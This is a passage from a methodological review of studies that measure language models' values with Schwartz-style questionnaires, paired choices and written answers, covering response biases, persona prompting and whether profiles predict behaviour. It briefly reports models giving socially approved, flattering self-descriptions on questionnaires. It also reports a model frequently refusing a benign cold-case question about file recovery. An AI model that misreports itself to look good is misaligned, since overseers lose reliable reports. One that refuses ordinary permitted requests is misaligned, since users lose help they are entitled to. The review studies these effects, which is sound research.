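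Other distortions remain after centring. The table shows how the ratings change for a model that, without distortion, would rate benevolence 5.5, security 4.5 and power 2 on a six-point scale.

| Distortion | Ratings (benevolence, security, power) | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5, 4.5, 2.0 | +1.50, +0.50, −2.00 |
| Uniform bias of 0.5 | 6.0, 5.0, 2.5 | +1.50, +0.50, −2.00 |
| Uniform bias of 1.5, cut off at 6 | 6.0, 6.0, 3.5 | +0.83, +0.83, −1.67 |
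| Only half the scale used | 4.5, 4.0, 2.75 | +0.75, +0.25, −1.00 |
| Pull toward approved answers | 6.0, 4.5, 1.5 | +2.00, +0.50, −2.50 |

With a bias of 1.5, benevolence would be rated 7, which is above the scale's maximum. It therefore gets the same rating as security, and no later calculation can recover the difference.

A compressed scale has a milder effect. If a model's answers move only a fraction s as far from the midpoint as its priorities warrant, its centred score for value v is s(θ_v − θ̄). The values stay in the same order, but the distances between them shrink.

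Compression and ceilings make it hard to compare the strength of a model's priorities with people's. GPT-4's very low dominance score in Rozen and colleagues' data may mean that it gives less priority to dominance than people do, or only that it uses the ends of the scale more. If it only used the ends more, its score for caring should also have been well above the human one. It was not, but a ceiling could have held that score down.

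### A pull toward approved answers

Centring is least useful when the bias depends on what the portrait describes. Suppose a model gives higher ratings to whatever people admire, and this adds d_v to the rating for value v. The centred score becomes

c_v = (θ_v − θ̄) + (d_v − d̄)

where d̄ is the average pull over all portraits. Only this average cancels. If people admire kindness and distrust ambition for power, the model's benevolence score goes up and its power score goes down. PVQ studies of models have found much the same pattern.

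Reverse-worded items would not remove the bias toward socially approved answers. A model that gives kind-sounding answers, whether to make a good impression or because of its training, will agree with kind statements and disagree with unkind ones. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts this pattern as a trait, so their estimate of bias leaves it out.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured socially desirable answering in nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered a personality questionnaire as 50 invented people whose personalities the researchers had specified, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. When the models rated single statements, the instruction to impress moved their answers significantly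 toward the approved answer in all 45 combinations of model and trait.

The researchers then put the same statements into 30 pairs, matched so that both were about equally admirable, and the models had to indicate which one described them better. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format was somewhat worse at recovering the personalities the researchers had specified, partly because it collected half as many answers.

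This experiment shows that models can present themselves favorably when told to, but not how much they do so without being told. Matched pairs would still be worth trying for values, and it should be easy to find portraits of benevolence and self-direction that people admire equally. It would be harder to find a power portrait as admirable as a typical benevolence portrait, so matching would help least with power, where it is most needed.

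Features of an item's content other than social approval also affect the answer. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including values, personality and well-being. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores between models. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences, while models at the other end more readily endorsed socially approved statements. This interpretation is only partial, because six properties of the items, including inner experience and social approval, explained 22.1% of the variation in how closely items were tied to the dimension.

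Portraits of hedonism and stimulation describe people who enjoy pleasure and excitement. A model that denies having experiences may give these portraits low ratings for that reason alone. Centring would not correct this, because the denial hardly affects portraits about rules or safety. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro come from the same developer but were far apart on Plisiecki and colleagues' dimension. If their PVQ profiles also differed on hedonism, a researcher would need to check whether the models had different priorities or only talked about themselves differently.

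### Topics, wording and languages

Even an unbiased score is of little use if it changes with the conversation. *Stick to your role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this with 21 models. Each model chatted briefly about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess and then answered the 40-item PVQ. The researchers correlated each model's ranking of the ten values after one topic with its ranking after another. The average correlation was 0.84 for the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and close to zero for some others. These models are long out of date, but the study showed that the stability of a profile should be tested for each model.

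More recent evidence on wording and language is fairly favorable to questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five models rewrite the instructions and found that the wording moderately affected self-reported values. It also gave ten models the questionnaire in English and Chinese, and each model's two value profiles correlated at 0.954 or higher. With a correlation this high, the top and bottom of a profile can change little between languages, although values with similar scores could still trade places. The correlation doesn't rule out a bias toward approved answers, because much the same answers may be approved in both languages.

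Questions that force a choice can be more sensitive to language, as the Korean and English dilemmas in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* showed. But *GYROval* found only small effects in a larger test. Its scenarios make a model choose between sacred and secular values or between obedience and emancipation, two contrasts drawn from World Values Survey research. Across eleven models, switching from English to Russian changed the share of secular or emancipative choices by about three percentage points on average. The models' rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.79 on the sacred–secular contrast and 0.90 on the obedience–emancipation contrast. Changing the temperature had even less effect.

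The stable ranking of models in *GYROval* may partly reflect a bias towards the second answer option, a problem much like the PVQ's lack of reversed portraits. The researchers kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where their automatic check could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in English, in Russian and at any temperature. A small pilot found no substantial effect of option order, but the researchers did not keep its details. They plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped.

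### Roles and tasks

A model's role has a larger effect. *GYROval* put 20 models in four roles: adviser, agent acting for a user, someone choosing on another person's behalf, and judge of someone else's behavior. On average, the models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time as agents and 80% of the time as judges. They were more permissive about what other people did than about what they would do for a user. A fixed preference for the second option is unlikely to explain this difference, since it would apply in every role. But the roles used different scenarios, which may account for some of the gap.

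The role affected some models much more than others. On the contrast between obedience and emancipation, DeepSeek V3.2 varied by 7 percentage points across the four roles, while GigaChat 2 Max varied by 46. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second of the 20 models in every role, but T-Lite moved from 19th to 4th. A developer who profiles a model as an adviser may therefore learn little about the values it will show when deployed as an agent.

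The task can affect a model's choices even when nobody assigns the model a role. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of countries or outcomes, either without context or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The models ranked categories of outcomes in roughly the same order across these settings, but their trade-offs changed a great deal. For example, the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another depended on what it was writing. Such exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47, far more than rewording or temperature could explain.

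When ranking countries, all five models favored richer countries more when the question came without context than they did on average. Questionnaires usually come without context too, so their results may also lie toward one end of a model's range. Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to context, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive. Greater capability may thus reduce the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured without making a model's values more constant from task to task.

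### Default and prompted values

In many studies, researchers give the model a persona before asking about values, as Rozen and colleagues did with names and occupations. The answers then depend on both the model's default behavior and how well it follows the instruction.

In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave a questionnaire on Hofstede's cultural dimensions to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. Without a persona, its answers were closer to those it gave as an American than to those it gave as a Saudi, but they matched neither. Switching from American to Saudi personas moved the answers overall in the direction of Hofstede's reported difference between the countries, under all eight ways of asking. The shift was 87% of the expected size in English and 62% in Arabic. On long-term orientation, however, the answers moved in the opposite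 direction, so a correct overall shift can hide a serious error on one dimension.

Role play may also be a poor way to find out what a model knows about other people's values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports that three of four models matched a country's answers to the World Values Survey better when asked to predict them than when asked to play a person from that country. The role also fades in longer conversations. When Kovač and colleagues had Mixtral play fictional characters, the characters' ranking on each value became much less stable as conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, and the characters drifted toward one neutral profile.

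Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked inside the models for the difference between default and prompted values. They collected replies to thousands of real user questions, some without instructions and some with an instruction to prioritize a particular Schwartz value. For each condition, they calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while writing) between replies that expressed the value and replies that did not. They could add this difference, called a "direction", to the model's activity to make it express the value more strongly.

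Adding the default direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B raised its PVQ score for the value by an average of 1.74 points on the six-point scale, and adding the prompted direction raised it by 2.21. After the researchers removed from each direction the part that overlapped with the other, the default direction raised the score by only 0.47 points, while the prompted direction still raised it by 1.62. Default and prompted values therefore share a component, but prompting also adds one that the default direction lacks.

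Part of what prompting adds seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions. The difference between the prompted and default directions was similar for all ten values, and adding this difference also made models more compliant on a translation task unrelated to values. Prompted values were also more stereotyped. When the researchers strengthened achievement with the prompted direction, the model often used words such as "achievement" and "goals", while the default direction led to words such as "work" and "project". The main experiments used small, old models, so the exact figures may not carry over. The results are still a reason for caution about profiles from persona prompts, which may look more coherent and human partly because the model is good at following instructions.

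### Which findings survive

The best-supported result from the questionnaires is that models give power a low priority. A bias that shifts all ratings equally can't produce this result, because power scores low relative to other values in the same profile. The result also doesn't depend on a rating scale, since hedonism or power came last for every model in Lee's forced-choice test. Chetvergov and colleagues compared the PVQ with three other formats, including free text. Power came last of the ten values in three of the four formats and eighth in the other. It scored low in free text partly because it seldom came up.

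The same comparison supports a high rank for benevolence, which was among the top four values in every format. Other parts of the PVQ profile did not hold in the other formats. Universalism ranked second on the PVQ but sixth, sixth and ninth in the others. Conformity ranked ninth on the PVQ but in the top three in all the others. The formats covered partly different sets of models, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

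A tendency to give socially approved answers could still explain the low power scores, since few people admire a desire to dominate others. If a model also discourages domination when it advises users or acts for them, it expresses a low priority for power, whatever the cause. If it does so only on questionnaires, the low score is an artifact of the test.

The evidence for small differences between models is much weaker. If one model scores half a point higher than another on security, the gap could come from a ceiling effect, a compressed scale or a difference in how readily the models give socially approved answers, and centring corrects none of these. Before claiming a real difference, researchers should at least show that it persists when the wording, the answer order and the model's task change.

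## Whether human value structure appears in model answers

Models give power a low priority in every format that researchers have tried, but this finding can be taken at face value only if "power" means the same thing for a model as for people. For people, the evidence that a value label measures a distinct value comes largely from correlations. Someone who identifies with one benevolence portrait usually identifies with the others, and ratings of a value tend to rise with ratings of its neighbors on Schwartz's circle and fall as ratings of its opposites rise.

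Correlations between values can be modest in real data. *Value Faces* (2026) scored the values people showed in their conversations and found that the correlations fell steadily from 0.26 for neighboring values to −0.17 for opposite ones. The table uses larger, made-up numbers to show how a group of models could depart from this pattern.

| Pair | Place on the circle | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
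| Two benevolence portraits | Same value | +0.60 | +0.55 |
| Benevolence and universalism | Neighbors | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Achievement and power | Neighbors | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Benevolence and achievement | Opposites | −0.30 | +0.45 |
| Universalism and power | Opposites | −0.40 | +0.45 |

The first row shows that portraits of the same value get similar answers in both groups, so a researcher who checked only this would see no problem. But a person with a high power score probably cares less than average about universalism, while a model with a high power score probably has a high universalism score too. The model's score mostly reflects how readily it agrees with portraits, and calling it "power" suggests a trade-off with universalism that the model's answers don't show.

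Centring the scores would remove much of this shared readiness, but it would also create negative correlations, because centred scores depend on one another. If k values have equal variance and the same number of portraits, the average correlation between them after centring must be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.11 for ten values. A few negative correlations are therefore weak evidence of human structure, which also requires them to appear between the same values as in human answers.

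Correlations also need respondents who differ from one another, and a single model is one respondent. Researchers have created variation by giving a model many personas, comparing many models, or running one model repeatedly. The choice of method greatly affects whether human value structure appears.

### One model, many personas

Rozen and colleagues had their six models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) answer the whole PVQ-RR in one session, so each of the 300 runs per prompt and temperature could count as one respondent. They compared five prompts:

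- The plain prompt assigned no persona.
- The name prompt added a title and a surname.
- The demographic prompt added a random age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- The character prompt added a short description of a person that the model had invented earlier.
- The "value anchor" prompt told the model to answer as a person with one leading value, in words taken from a different questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

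For each prompt, the researchers correlated the nineteen values across the 300 runs and used a program to map the values, placing strongly correlated ones close together, much as Schwartz had done with human answers. They then rotated and shifted the map to fit a map of people's answers, and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. Identical maps score 0. On the usual scaling of this measure, two maps of nineteen randomly placed points would score about 0.92. The table gives the scores at a temperature of 0.7.

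| Model | Plain | Name | Demographic | Character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With the value anchor, every model's map correlated closely with the human map (0.87 to 0.95). The other personas produced a close match for some models and a poor one for others. The plain prompt produced the worst match overall, and GPT-4's map at temperature 0 was no closer to the human map than a random one (0.92).

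Rozen and colleagues also found out why the anchor works. Models gave the highest score to the leading value, slightly lower scores to its neighbors, and the lowest scores to values on the other side of the circle. For all models except Gemma 2 9B, the scores followed a sine wave. Suppose that a model with an anchor at angle α on the circle gives the value at angle φ a score of cos(φ − α). If the researchers use anchors from all around the circle equally often, the correlation between two values at angles φ₁ and φ₂ is

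r = cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

For ten evenly spaced values, this gives 0.81 for neighbors and −1 for opposites. The circle therefore appears because the model can identify which values go with the anchor and because the researchers chose anchors from every part of the circle, whereas nobody assigns people their leading values in this way.

The model still had to work out eighteen values from a prompt that mentioned one, and Rozen and colleagues take this as a sign that models implicitly understand how human values relate to one another. At the least, it shows that a model can give a believable account of how a person with a given priority would answer. *Teaching Values to Machines*, a follow-up with one of the same researchers, extends this to seven models, including the more recent GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. The models scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 means the maps are identical, and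 larger models did not consistently score higher.

Neither study shows much about the assistant that users meet when nobody assigns it a persona. In an earlier version of their paper, Rozen and colleagues concluded that models cannot be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. Under the plain prompt, answers to portraits of the same value conflicted, which is a fair objection to the default profile. GPT-4 also ranked obeying rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for close people 18th, where people rank it first.

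But the poor maps are weak evidence against coherence. With the plain prompt at temperature 0, hardly anything differs between runs except whether the portraits say "him" or "her", so the correlations are little more than noise. A person with firm priorities who filled in the form 300 times in a row might not produce the circle either.

### Fifty models as respondents

Comparing different models gives researchers real variation without role play. Plisiecki and colleagues gave their 45 questionnaires to 50 models, asking each question in a new conversation without specifying who was answering. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, based on what its items had most in common, and looked for components shared by all 45 scores.

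The first component, which they link to inner experience and social approval, explained nearly half of the variation, compared with 12.0% for the second and 6.8% for the third. Scores on 32 of the questionnaires had a correlation with this component stronger than 0.5 in either direction. For the questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for clear answers, the correlation was above 0.9. These are different subjects in human psychology, but a model's score on one of them strongly predicts its scores on the others.

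The models' answers differed much less when Plisiecki and colleagues told them to answer as a typical human. This was to be expected, since they were all describing the same average person, but the drop was much larger for some items than for others. Answers to a typical item varied about 2.5 times as much without the instruction as with it. The ratio was almost 16 for "I seek out pleasure in life", from a 30-item Schwartz survey, and 13 for an item on valuing one's creativity and individuality. The models seem to give similar answers about how much these things matter to people, but different answers about whether they matter to the models themselves. If so, a difference between two models' hedonism scores may mostly reflect whether each model describes itself as having human values, rather than how much it values pleasure.

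The study doesn't test the circle, because it gives the whole Schwartz survey a single score. It also has no human sample that answered all 45 questionnaires, so we don't know how large the first component would be in people. But the researchers have published their data, and anyone could calculate separate scores for Schwartz's values, center them and see which correlate. Only 35 models answered every item of the survey, so each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.17. Averages over all neighboring pairs and all opposite pairs would be more precise and might be enough to show whether the circle exists among models that haven't been told whom to imitate.

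### Sorting 140 statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a Q-sort, a method that prevents participants from rating everything highly. They wrote 140 moral statements, such as "Rules should apply equally to everyone, regardless of their social status." Thirty-five people from 22 countries placed each one in a column from −4 to +4, according to how much it was worth prioritizing as a general moral principle. Each column had a quota, from 8 statements at either end to 28 in the middle.

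Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, for 240 sorts in all.

The researchers then grouped people who had sorted the statements similarly and found three shared viewpoints, held by 22, 8 and 5 people. Each statement's positions in the three viewpoints served as its coordinates. For each model, the researchers derived three coordinates per statement from the differences between the model's ten runs. They then rotated the model's arrangement of statements to fit the human one and correlated the two.

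The models' answers matched the human value structure only weakly. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 0.372, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 0.371, and most of the other scores were below 0.25. A second measure, which compares the distances between statements, never rose above 0.18. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best match was only 0.065, even though it gave almost the same ranking every time. Two Qwen3 models gave exactly the same ranking every time, so there were no differences to analyze.

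These scores are poor evidence that models lack human value structure. The human coordinates describe how people with different outlooks disagree, while a model's coordinates describe how its answers vary over ten runs of one prompt. In a stable model, that variation amounts to a few accidental swaps, and there is no reason to expect it to resemble disagreement between people. Giving each model a range of personas, or treating the twelve models as twelve respondents, would have made the comparison fairer.

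Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem. They correlated each model's average ranking with each human viewpoint and kept the highest correlation for each model. The median across models was only 0.14 and the maximum 0.33, which looks like real disagreement between models and people about priorities.

However, the human viewpoints are strange. In the largest, which the researchers named "Empathic Protection", the lowest column includes the statements that a society with widespread hunger and homelessness is failing morally and that protecting civil liberties is a core task of a just society. The instructions described this column as "extremely unacceptable". Hardly anyone rejects these ideas, so the most likely explanations are that the quotas forced people to put statements they agreed with there, that some people sorted carelessly, or that the data contain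 an error. The viewpoints barely changed when the researchers left out one person at a time, but this check would not detect a problem that affected most of the sorts.

The choice of statements also limits the study. Zheng and colleagues assigned each of the 140 statements to one of Schwartz's nineteen values. Concern for all people has 42 statements, hedonism has one, and stimulation, humility and power over resources have none, so even a perfect match would have left part of Schwartz's circle of values untested.

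The study's clearest warning is that GPT-5.1's average rankings under different wordings of the prompt correlated at only 0.10 at one temperature and 0.30 at the other. The researchers ran each version just three times, and GPT-5.1 was inconsistent even with the original wording, so ranking 140 statements at once may have been too hard for it. If so, the method can't reveal its priorities.

### Absorbed values or similar words

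The best evidence of human value structure thus comes from models with an assigned value, and it has two possible explanations. The models may have learned from human writing which priorities tend to go together in a person, or they may give similar ratings to sentences with similar meanings, which would require no knowledge of people's priorities.

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, showed how much of the human value structure can be recovered from similarity of meaning alone, without any person or model answering a question. They converted all 57 PVQ-RR portraits with embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtracted the average list from each one and correlated the results. The subtraction matters because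 the portraits all have the same form, which makes their lists more alike and hides the negative correlations.

The resulting map was roughly a circle. Across the 171 pairs of values, the correlations between texts correlated at 0.74 with those between people's answers and accounted for 55% of their variation. Portraits of the same value were also slightly more consistent in their text than in people's answers, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.70. A model could therefore produce both a circle and respectable reliability just by responding to the questionnaire's wording.

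This would also explain the results with the value anchor. "Obeying all rules and laws" is close in meaning to the conformity portraits and far from those about making one's own decisions, so a model that rated portraits by their similarity to the prompt would produce something like the sine wave Rozen and colleagues found.

A few results suggest that model answers may reflect some human value structure. Some of the value-anchor maps had a correlation of about 0.95 with the human map, while Pellert and colleagues' text map matched it at 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the two groups calculated the match differently and evenly spread anchors help to produce a neat circle.

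*Teaching Values to Machines* offers a better clue. It also gave models questionnaires about behavior, such as donating to charity, and checked whether the links between values and behavior resembled those in people. In one condition, the prompt didn't describe a value and contained only a PVQ supposedly filled in by someone with a certain priority. The portraits were the same for every priority, so a model could infer the priority only from the ratings. For GPT-OSS-120B, the links matched the human ones about as well with the completed PVQ (a correlation of 0.68) as with a description in words (0.66), but for Qwen3-235B the correlation was only 0.17 with the PVQ, compared with 0.56 with the description. So at least one model did more than react to value words in the prompt, though it could still have picked out the highly rated portraits and looked for answers that resembled them.

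Looking inside the models hasn't settled the question. For each of ten values, Han and colleagues examined the part of the model's internal direction that the default and prompted conditions share. Two components explained 72.5% of the variation between these shared directions, and plotting them reproduced Schwartz's groups. The differences between default and prompted directions showed no such order. But the researchers calculated the directions from texts that expressed the values, and texts about similar values use similar language, which could produce the same groups even if the model didn't share the human value structure.

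The two explanations also overlap. Embedding models learn from what people write, and they may place ambition near wealth partly because people who want one often write about the other. People may also give similar answers to similar sentences in a questionnaire. Both the PVQ-RR and Schwartz's theory are available online, so a model's training data may have included descriptions of the circle, although Pellert and colleagues doubt that this affected their results much. Similarity of meaning is still the simpler explanation for most of the structure found so far, because it requires only the text of the portraits.

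### A test that could separate them

The useful test cases are values that people's answers and the meanings of the portraits place differently. Stimulation, for example, is closer to hedonism in Pellert and colleagues' text map than in the map based on people's answers. A model that has learned how people's priorities fit together should place stimulation where people do.

Researchers could run this test on all 171 pairs at once. Suppose that text similarity has a correlation of 0.74 with the human pattern, as Pellert and colleagues found, and 0.90 with a model's pattern. If the model follows people only as far as the text does, its pattern should have a correlation of about 0.74 × 0.90 = 0.67 with the human one. If the actual figure is 0.80, the partial correlation, which is what remains after removing the influence of the text, is

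(0.80 − 0.74 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.74²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.46

A result like this would be good evidence that the model had learned something about people that the embeddings did not capture. Researchers would need to repeat the analysis with several embedding models, because a weak one would miss some similarity of meaning and make the remainder look too large.

New portraits would make the test stronger, and the models could not have memorized them. "He wants to lead the group so that he can protect its weakest members" and "He wants to lead the group so that the others have to obey him" share most of their words, but the first expresses benevolence and the second expresses power. Portraits about driving a neighbor to the hospital and keeping a friend's secret would share few words, but both would express benevolence. The personas should mention only circumstances, such as age and occupation,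 so that the prompt doesn't name the value the model is supposed to show. If people in those circumstances answered the same portraits, researchers could see whether the models' ratings matched those people's ratings or depended on the portraits' wording.

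## Whether a profile predicts what a model does

A value profile can be useful even if a model's answers don't form Schwartz's circle, provided it predicts what the model does. For example, a developer who reads that a model ranks security above self-direction will want to know what advice it will give a user who is thinking of leaving a safe job. If the profile doesn't predict that advice, it won't help the developer, even if the answers form a perfect circle.

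A ranking of a model's values based on one set of choices may predict further choices of the same kind, but it may not predict what the model writes without being given options or how it behaves in a task unrelated to values.

### From ratings to choices

In the STONIC study of August 2026, Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 configurations of open models, each a single model version with fixed settings, on 5,144 situations. The situations came from four existing collections, and 3,000 of them were dilemmas about AI risks. Each situation had two or five ready-made responses. The researchers asked the models to rate each response separately by how close it was to their own thoughts, to choose between pairs of responses in both orders, and to write a short answer without seeing any responses.

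To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers scored each choice 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the other one, and 0.5 if it had rated both the same. Random choices would average 0.5. Only 17 of the 35 configurations gave enough usable answers to calculate this score. Most of the other 18 had no training after pretraining and rarely answered in the required format.

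Ten of the 17 models met all of the study's criteria, with averages from 0.67 to 0.86 and a median of 0.73. The other seven averaged between 0.58 and 0.70. Their ratings also predicted their choices to a statistically significant degree in all four collections, so they can only have failed the requirement for enough valid answers in every collection. The count of ten therefore partly reflects how well models follow a format.

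Ties may also lower the averages. A model that rated both responses the same in half of the pairs, and always chose the higher-rated one in the other half, would average only 0.75. So ratings are a decent guide to what a model will choose from the same set of responses.

The order of the responses affected the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten leaned toward the first response and eight toward the second. The first response received between 39% and 66% of choices, depending on the configuration.

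### From ratings to written answers

Chetvergov and colleagues also scored the ready-made responses and the models' own answers for Schwartz's ten values, which gave each model a profile in each format. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between the rating and choice profiles, 0.43 between the rating and written-answer profiles, and 0.50 between the choice and written-answer profiles.

The comparison favors agreement between ratings and choices. Both profiles come from the same ready-made responses, so a mistake in scoring a response affects both in the same way. The written answers are new texts with their own scoring errors. Part of the drop from 0.73 may therefore come from the scoring rather than from what models write when they have no options to choose from.

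A stricter test was whether a model's written answer to a situation resembled the responses it had endorsed for that situation more than those it had endorsed for others. It did, but the median difference was only 0.07 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. For ratings and choices, the differences ranged from 0.44 to 0.87. The PVQ-40 questionnaire was the worst predictor of written answers. Across 14 configurations, its profiles had a correlation of only 0.04 with the profiles of what the models wrote.

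Models preferred their own answers much more consistently. The researchers paired each written answer with the ready-made responses and had the model that wrote it choose. A model scored +1 if it picked its own answer in both presentation orders, −1 if it picked the ready-made response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 eligible configurations preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79.

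Models often preferred their own answer to the stock responses, even when its value profile differed from the profile of their ratings. Chetvergov and colleagues regard this as continuity of behavior, but it reveals little about values. The models may recognize their own style, or their answers may fit the situation better. Including another model's answer to the same situation among the options would help separate these explanations.

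### Why the researchers keep the formats apart

Chetvergov and colleagues refuse to average the profiles from ratings, choices and written answers into one, because the three can differ, as they did for GLM-4.7. Across all situations, stimulation and benevolence ranked highest in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its written answers. An average would probably put benevolence near the top, but most users only read the model's answers, where they would mostly see security and achievement.

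Written answers are also hard to score. The researchers applied five scoring methods to the same texts. The method that used ValueLlama found a value in 53% of the answers, while the other four found one in 96% or 97%. Those four differed widely in how often they found several values in one answer, from 1% of the answers to 96%. In a check on 200 answers, three human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so their labels could not fully settle which method was right.

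Averaging would also require deciding how to treat answers in which the scorer found no value. Suppose a model's security score is 0.6 in half of its answers, and the scorer finds no value in the other half. Counting the unscored answers as zeros would lower the model's security score to 0.3, even though none of its answers showed less concern for security. Chetvergov and colleagues treat such answers as missing. As a result, no configuration had enough scored text in all four collections to meet their standard for a shared profile. Whether any of these models has a shared profile therefore remains unmeasured.

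### Ranking 3,302 values

A longer list might predict behavior better because its values are more specific. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, using data from the stress-testing study by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues. The data contain 43,960 questions, each with a conflict between two of 3,302 values. The values include "dramatic craft", "copyright respect" and "self-preservation".

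For each question and value, a model wrote a scale of possible replies from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favoring it), then placed the tested models' actual replies on that scale. Hua and colleagues treated each question as a contest between its two values and used the Bradley-Terry method to rank all 3,302 values for each tested model. They added a term for questions worded to favor one side.

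They then built the ranking from 90% of the questions and used it to predict the winners in the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. Guessing would be right half the time. Its predictions were correct 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. All of these models are now old, but the spread still shows that one method can give a useful ranking for one model and a nearly useless one for another.

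The higher figures may reflect a model's tendency to refuse or comply rather than thousands of separate priorities. In one question, a volunteer on a cold case asks how the police recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to explain, and its reply scored 2 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing". Legal justice scored higher even though both scores are below the neutral midpoint of 3 and the reply helped with neither value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of these requests, according to Zhang, Sleight and colleagues. Its ranking may mostly reflect which values a refusal appears to serve, and Grok-4's may reflect which values compliance serves. Comparing the figures with those from a ranking based only on how often a model refuses would show how much the 3,302 values add.

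Zhang, Sleight and colleagues kept these 43,960 questions because twelve models disagreed about them. Hua and colleagues report that the rankings for Claude and Grok are negatively correlated, but choosing questions on which models disagree makes the models at the two extremes look like opposites. They may agree on most everyday requests. Each question also involves only two values, so there are only about 27 questions per value.

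### Longer conversations and refusals

Hua and colleagues also tested the rankings in longer conversations using Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one AI agent questions another model and a grader scores the exchange. They ran four conversations for each of 20 pairs of values. The higher-ranked value usually scored higher in Petri too, though less reliably for GPT-4.1-mini.

The gaps between values probably explain the difference. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking implied that dramatic craft would beat narrative restraint 85% of the time, while Grok-4's implied 99.9%. Hua and colleagues had chosen models with predictable rankings and pairs of values with large gaps, so the test shows that strong preferences can carry over to conversations, but not that typical ones do. The rankings also predicted the differences between models for only some model pairs.

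The rankings did not predict refusals. The researchers wrote ten requests that a model might refuse, and reworded them to suit each model's top values. In one, an angry user asks for reasons women drive badly. The version for Grok-4, which ranked academic excellence highly, adds that the user is on the way home from a calculus exam. The rewording did not generally make models more likely to comply with these requests or with a larger set that Claude generated. The one exception, Grok-4 on the generated requests (p = 0.02), could easily be chance given the number of comparisons.

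Hua and colleagues suggest that training gives models something like hard rules about refusals, which override other values. This is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Insulting women drivers does not advance academic excellence, so a model that valued academic excellence would have no reason to comply. A better test would use requests where complying would serve the value, such as a request for help with a chemistry assignment on a sensitive topic.

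### Stated values and chosen actions

Several studies ask a model about a value and then check whether it chooses actions that express it. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 of Schwartz's specific values in 132 scenarios, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work or religion. In each scenario, the models first agreed or disagreed with each value, then chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it.

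Shen and colleagues report large gaps, with alignment scores from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Yet the two answers conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases. The figures differ because the alignment score, known as F1, ignores cases in which the model accepts the value both times. Suppose that, in 100 cases, a model accepts the value in both tasks 80 times, rejects it in both 5 times and switches 15 times. It is consistent 85% of the time, but its F1 score is

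2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 15) = 0.40

Simple consistency has the opposite problem, since it can be high by chance. A model that accepted values 80% of the time in each task, independently, would still be consistent in 68% of cases. Most of the models were consistent about 85% of the time, so their statements predicted their choices to some extent. GPT-3.5-turbo's statements hardly predicted its choices. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts between statement and choice, it rejected a value and then chose the action that was supposed to express it.

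Some of these conflicts arise because the actions are ambiguous evidence of a value. In one example, a model disagrees with "social power" and then chooses to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. The researchers count this as an endorsement of social power, but a competent manager with no wish to dominate anyone could just as well make the same choice.

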